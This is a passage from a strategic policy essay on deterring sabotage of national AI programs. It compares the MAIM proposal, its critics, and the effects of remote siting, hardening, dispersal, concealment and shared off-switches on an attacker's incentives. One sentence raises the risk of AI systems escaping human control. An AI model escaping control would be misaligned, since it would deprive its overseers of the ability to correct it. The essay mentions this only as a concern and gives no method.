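In March 2025, the month the MAIM proposal appeared, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published a commentary criticizing it. They thought it would be very hard to know when a rival's AI work had become dangerous enough to attack. Each government would therefore watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia," they wrote, and could easily misread what it saw. They warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

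They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a government that halts its AI program loses essentially as much as one that suffers an attack, because both lose the program. The losses are not quite equal, since the government that continues also loses the money it spent in the meantime and may end up in a war. But halting is a certain loss, while an attack might fail or never come, so a government that badly wants superintelligence could reasonably take the chance.

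In his later essay, Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium. He argues that the nuclear peace held because neither side could get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM would base peace on a standing threat to strike first. Under his proposal, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing so that it doesn't fall far behind, and make its society much harder to disrupt. For data centers, that means hiding some, spreading them out, hardening and actively defending them, and building spare capacity.

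Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Part of the difficulty, Delaney explains, is that it is hard to think of anything the United States could say before it became dominant that would still bind it afterward. He suggests that the United States could build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to make a new system without that safeguard. But he doubts that Washington would accept this constraint, and China would have to trust that the safeguard worked.

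Mazarr thinks modest reassurance could be enough because he expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly. He worries more about terrorists using AI to design a pathogen or AI systems escaping human control, and bombing a rival's data centers would be a poor remedy for either. By most reports, Chinese experts don't think a moment of decisive defeat is approaching, and they care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model. He concedes that this could change if a single clear threshold appeared.

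In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) reach a similar conclusion for the United States. They want the country to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop counters to new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Their strategy aims to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

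That strategy combines resilience, which makes an attack on American AI less likely to succeed, with countermeasures, which reduce L, the loss a country expects if it waits while a rival pulls ahead. Countermeasures mainly reduce L for the country that builds them. American defenses against AI-enabled weapons would make Washington less afraid of Chinese progress but would do little to reassure Beijing. The strategy would therefore work better if China followed it too, which might mean accepting Chinese defenses that American planners would rather not face.

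In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller gives another reason to prefer protection. Most measures that protect an AI program give its owner little power to attack anyone, so they should alarm a rival less than new missiles would. But the owner has to pay for them up front, whether or not an attack ever comes, and companies that see no need for the expense will resist it. Partial protection may also achieve little, because an attacker can target whatever remains weak, such as the power lines to a well-defended building.

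### The reply from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the RAND critics blame MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence. They argue that poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even without a proposed system of deterrence, and that spies and military hackers don't need a new doctrine to start preparing attacks on data centers. In their view, MAIM would make this standoff safer by getting both sides to discuss in advance what they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They fear that the alternative is a secretive race in heavily hardened sites, which they expect to end in panic.

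This answers the charge that MAIM creates the paranoia, but it doesn't quite apply to agreed exposure. Governments would be suspicious without MAIM, but they would not necessarily leave their data centers open to attack. Agreed exposure makes sabotage easier, so its supporters have to show that easier sabotage makes war less likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't accept secure retaliation as the right standard. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, which worked by disrupting the program and did not depend on retaliating for an Iranian attack. The comparison fits denial, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both have them. The contest with Iran also escalated, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran five months after Hendrycks and Khoja published their reply.

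Hendrycks and Khoja's stronger argument is that a protected AI project could be a bid for dominance that a rival has no way to stop. A missile submarine that nobody can find lets its owner retaliate, but it leaves the other side able to retaliate too. If they are right about superintelligence, a training project in an impregnable bunker could eventually take away the rival's ability to retaliate. The closest nuclear precedent would then be a nationwide missile defense, which the superpowers banned in 1972 partly because a country behind a reliable shield could attack with little fear of retaliation.

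The argument for exposing data centers depends on superintelligence being decisive. If Mazarr and Fearon are right that it would not disarm a nuclear power, a protected project is just a well-defended research site. But a rival that agreed with them would also have little reason to attack an exposed one. Exposure therefore matters most when a rival believes the stakes are enormous. It lets that rival stop a dangerous project, but also a harmless one that it has misjudged.

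A country can protect its data centers by threatening retaliation as well as by physically hardening them. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its sites, keeps rivals guessing about its progress, and commits to massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. A commenter who defends MAIM below their article calls the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilizing. The threat could protect a site within days of being announced, but only if the rival believed that a president would start a major war over a data center.

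### What deterrence needs besides an exposed target

David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* for MIRI, drew up seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted step without crossing a red line.
2. The government making the threat can monitor that line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. It is able to carry out the threat.
5. It is willing to do so.
6. The threatened loss outweighs what the rival would gain.
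7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

Agreed exposure mainly helps a government carry out its threat. If the agreement also requires both sides to disclose their sites, monitoring becomes somewhat easier. Exposure does little for the other conditions, including the red lines, which Abecassis thinks are MAIM's weakest point.

Hendrycks and his coauthors would treat fully automated AI research as a red line. Abecassis objects that this line comes very late. A model that is good at ordinary programming is probably also good at AI research, so its owner could cross the line by assigning it to that research. Developers also can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after the main training run. A foreign government would have to work all this out from a distance.

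He also finds the plan for better monitoring circular. Governments are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. But if they need inspections to know when a rival has crossed a red line, they can't make a credible threat to respond until the inspections are in place. They might have to threaten something else, such as ordinary industry, which would be a dangerous way to open talks about inspections.

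Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a rival would have months or years between the start of automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. This is a reasonable defense of vagueness, but a company that makes its coding model a little better each month is doing something every government now regards as legal and normal, so it has much less reason for caution than someone planning to black out American cities.

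Even an exposed project may be hard to stop. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. AI chips come in several designs and belong to different companies, and an operator who noticed an attack could cut the power. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, American and Chinese players often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Progress slowed but never stopped, even when the players used missiles. Such games reflect their designers' and players' assumptions, but the result fits the strike model, in which bombing caused a delay of a few years at most.

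Abecassis therefore prefers a red line much earlier in the process, when companies make advanced chips or gather large numbers of them in data centers. Outsiders can see both more easily than they can see what a model is learning. The major drawback is that a limit on chips would also hold back medicine, science and ordinary business.

### Six ways to build, and what each does to an attacker

Delaney's two opposite sets of policies cover more than data centers. Supporters of the MAIM standoff would also try to make China more worried about superintelligence and would prepare war plans for disabling a rival's project. Supporters of an American lead would also try to convince China that Washington has no plan to crush it. He thinks a reasonable person could choose either set, depending on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers make superintelligence safe,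 and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one that America led.

Combining protection with exposure is difficult because, as Mueller writes, a country "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." But governments and companies don't have to make the same choice for everything, and the available designs affect an attacker in quite different ways.

| Design | Attacker's cost | Attacker's gain | Owner's loss if attacked |
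|---|---|---|---|
| Remote siting | Lower | About the same | Fewer lives, the same chips |
| Hardening | Low during construction, high afterward | Large during construction, small afterward | Small if the protection holds |
| Dispersal | Higher, with more sites to hit | Smaller for each site | Smaller for each site |
| Concealment | Higher, because the attacker must first find the site | Hard to judge | Small, unless the rival attacks on suspicion |
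| Exposed training, protected services | Low for training, high for services | A delay to AI, with little wartime advantage | Research, but no essential services |
| Joint off-switch | Very low | A delay until the owner restarts | Time, but no chips |

### Remote siting

Moving a data center away from a city saves lives if someone attacks it, but also makes the attack easier to order. If a strike on a remote site had a 10 percent chance of starting a general war, its expected loss would be 6, the figure used earlier for a limited attack. If the same site were in a suburb and the chance were 30 percent, the expected loss would be 18.

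With L at 35, the attacker would need a 17 percent chance of ending the danger for good to make a strike on the remote data center worthwhile, compared with 51 percent for the suburban one. Developers usually choose a site because of land and electricity prices, but their choice also makes a large difference to this threshold.

Remote sites could still lower the risk of war. In this example, each attack on a remote site is a third as likely to start a war, so moving the sites reduces the total risk as long as attacks become less than three times as likely. Nobody has good estimates of either number. Remote siting looks sensible if a government thinks some sabotage is bound to happen, but the government should hesitate if it thinks only fear of escalation prevents sabotage.

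Putting data centers among civilians for protection would be hard to defend morally, and an attacker might strike anyway. Governments have better ways to deter sabotage. Mueller singles out the ability to trace covert attacks, which makes them riskier for the attacker without threatening anyone who has no plans to attack.

### Hardening, and the years before it is finished

A finished bunker would make an attack less likely to succeed and reduce the owner's losses. The main problem is construction time. Colossus 2 reached its August 2026 capacity in about sixteen months. If an underground site took three to five times as long, as Hendrycks and colleagues estimate, it would take four to nearly seven years.

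During those years the rival can see that its time to act is running out. Let q be the probability that the project turns out to be a real bid for dominance and, as before, let r be the probability that an attack fails to end the danger for good. Suppose q and r are both 30 percent, a limited attack brings the rival an expected loss A of 6, and losing the race would bring it a loss of 70. The rival's expected losses are then as follows.

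| What the rival does | Formula | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks now | A + qrL | 12.3 |
| Waits, and attacks only if the bid proves real | q(A + rL) | 8.1 |
| Never attacks | qL | 21 |

If the site will stay exposed, the rival does best to wait, and seven times out of ten it never attacks. But if the site will soon be out of reach, attacking now is better than losing the chance, so the rival bombs the site during construction even though the project is probably harmless. Giving governments less reason to attack early may be the best argument for agreeing to keep sites exposed.

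The commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford's article concluded that a government could threaten to sabotage a rival's large underground data center during construction. The threat would be easier to carry out at that stage because the site would hold few chips and few people. The owner would lose some concrete and a year or two of work.

The result depends heavily on how likely the rival project is to recover from an attack and win anyway. If that chance is above about 71 percent, bombing the building site does the attacker more harm than good. In the strike model, attacks gain only a few years, so a well-informed government might leave the site alone. A higher risk of war would have the same effect. If the expected harm from the attack itself were 18 rather than 6, striking now would lead to a total expected loss of 24.3, which is worse than never attacking.

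Owners can also take smaller measures, such as adding spare transformers, backup power lines and better defenses against drones. These would help against saboteurs and small raids without putting a project permanently out of reach, but they would help much less against a state that used its best missiles. Delaney notes that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could damage power grids and electronics over a very wide area, and concrete around one building would not keep the grid outside it running.

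### Dispersal

Spreading chips across many data centers works roughly like putting only one warhead on each silo-based missile, because each successful hit destroys less. Suppose that a training run needs 70 percent of a company's chips and that a saboteur has an 80 percent chance of disabling any site he attacks. If all the chips are at one site, a single attack has an 80 percent chance of stopping the run. If they are split equally among ten sites, he must disable four to stop it. He has a 41 percent chance of doing so if he attacks four sites and a 90 percent chance if he attacks six.

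Spreading the chips across six sites instead of one makes an attack on all of them harder to pass off as an accident, and if the attacker uses missiles, it looks more like the start of a war. Dispersal therefore makes an attack riskier for the attacker as well as less rewarding. But the owner loses some efficiency, because chips in different cities exchange data more slowly than chips in one building, and it has more sites to guard against spies and thieves.

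A bunker's completion date could make a rival feel it had to act before then, but a dispersed program has no such deadline. Each new site makes sabotage a little harder, which slowly weakens the threat on which MAIM depends. The same commenter suggested that states that favor mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their compute concentrated. Such a treaty would resemble the proposal to confine mobile missiles to a small square, which Kent found could make the missiles too easy to destroy. Supporters of the AI treaty would want data centers to be easy to destroy, so they would need to be confident that this encouraged rivals to wait rather than attack.

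The American AI industry is already fairly dispersed, though no government planned this. Mueller points out that making the industry vulnerable enough to reassure a rival would be physically difficult, because it is large and has a lot of duplication. It would also be politically difficult, because private companies own most of it. China could more easily order its companies to concentrate their chips, but it has fewer chips and would give up more of its protection.

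### Concealment and the observability problem

Hiding a data center may protect it completely until someone finds it. But one secret site casts doubt on the whole agreement, because a rival can't be sure what else is hidden. Nuclear powers tolerated hidden submarines because they knew roughly how many the other side had and what the missiles could do. A government that discovered an undeclared training site wouldn't know how many others there were or what they had produced.

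Jason Ross Arnold, in his AI Frontiers article on superintelligence deterrence, argues that governments would struggle to judge each other's progress even if neither hid anything. They can count chips and data centers, but better algorithms may matter just as much, and satellites can't photograph those. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than competing American models. Progress could also come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret it, and rivals would have to monitor at least a dozen American companies that are developing advanced models, many of them at several locations.

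A government can overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress in AI. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a new kind of model that puts China far in front. Each side also knows that the other may panic and attack, and this fear could lead it to attack first.

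These mistakes weaken the argument that exposure lets a rival wait. Let d be the chance that the rival recognizes a real bid for dominance in time to attack it. Waiting then has an expected loss of

q[d(A + rL) + (1 − d)L].

With the numbers used for the building site, the loss from waiting is 21 − 12.9d. The loss from attacking at once is still 12.3, so waiting is better only if d is above about 67 percent. If half of all harmless projects also set off a false alarm and an attack, d would have to be above about 84 percent. A government that trusts its spies less than that gains little from knowing that the site will still be open to attack next year.

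Leaving a data center exposed to missiles is therefore not much use unless outsiders can also inspect it. A data center may stand in an open field while nobody outside the company knows what its chips are doing. Knowing that probably does more to reduce the fear of a surprise than being able to strike it.

In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Her view supports transparency but gives no particular reason to leave data centers undefended. In another chapter, Miles Brundage warns that racing already leads companies to cut corners on safety, so a faster race would bring its own risks.

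Spying can provide some of the missing transparency, which is one reason MAIM's supporters might accept imperfect cybersecurity. Arnold replies that spies sent to measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods and speed up their own country's work. Theft narrows the gap between the two countries, so the one behind has less to fear from waiting, but the leader has more reason to tighten security. It may also put dangerous models in the hands of people whom neither government can deter.

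### Exposing only the training sites

A more selective agreement would leave the largest training clusters exposed and let each country protect the computers that run hospitals, banks, power grids and military warning systems. This would guard against the most dangerous kind of preemptive attack, because a strike on the exposed sites would slow AI research without disabling any country's missile warning systems. It would also spare civilians much of the kind of harm they suffered when Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centers in 2026.

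The agreement would have to stop owners from using protected chips for forbidden work, because in peacetime a cluster may serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. Even a small allowance could be controversial. If the United States protected a tenth of its compute, it would have about 7 percent of the world's total in protected sites, while China has about 10 percent in all. Chinese officials might well see the compute exempted for hospitals and banks as a reserve for AI research.

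Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, say that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same, so inspectors would need to see the algorithms and data that governments and companies most want to keep secret. But they also show that governments can make civilian and military uses of a technology easier to distinguish by deploying them differently. Early long-range missiles and space rockets were deployed in much the same way, until the superpowers put missiles in hardened silos and kept space launchers above ground, which let outsiders tell them apart.

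Governments could do something similar by giving protected services their own kind of chip, or by limiting the connections between protected buildings so that their chips couldn't easily train a large model together. An inspector could check the wiring without reading the software. The owner would lose some flexibility. A determined cheat could probably rewire a building, but the work would take time and might be noticeable.

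### An off-switch both governments can use

A joint off-switch would let governments halt large training runs without breaking anything. If either government could use it alone, it would lose almost nothing by halting the other's runs, and a mistaken halt would do almost no damage. If an analyst mistook a Chinese cloud project for a race to superintelligence, the error would interrupt the project for some weeks instead of starting a war.

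A switch with so few drawbacks is also tempting to use. By Williamson's standard, it is a poor hostage because the government holding it gains from using it. The United States or China might halt a rival's training run to help its own companies or to apply pressure in a trade dispute. The victim would probably retaliate in kind, and both governments might soon disconnect their switches.

Requiring both governments to agree before a shutdown would prevent this abuse, but it would be useless against a country trying to gain dominance, which would refuse. The opposite rule would let the largest runs continue only while both governments kept approving them, giving each a veto over the other's most powerful AI. This would suit governments that feared superintelligence more than each other, but a country with a long lead would have the most to give up.

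Any agreement on shutdown switches should exclude military systems, because a switch that could disable missile warning or command would create the same pressure to strike first as a data center that runs missile defense. Like selective exposure, the agreement would therefore require separating training from essential services, as well as confidence that nobody had a hidden site that the switch couldn't disable.

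Hendrycks and Khoja describe early work on some of the technology this would need as promising, including ways to verify where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. They present MAIM as a stopgap until such checks are ready. Delaney considers verification research worthwhile regardless of MAIM's merits, because it would help governments enforce an agreement if they later wanted one.

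A switch also needs a means of enforcement in case an owner refuses to obey. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for an international halt to advanced AI development and said the countries enforcing it should be willing to bomb a data center that broke the rules. Abecassis cites that proposal as a forerunner of MAIM. Such an attack would enforce a published limit that many countries had accepted, so it might be easier to predict than one based on a rival's private fears. But it would still be an attack on another country's territory, and if that country were China or the United States, the danger of nuclear war would be much the same.
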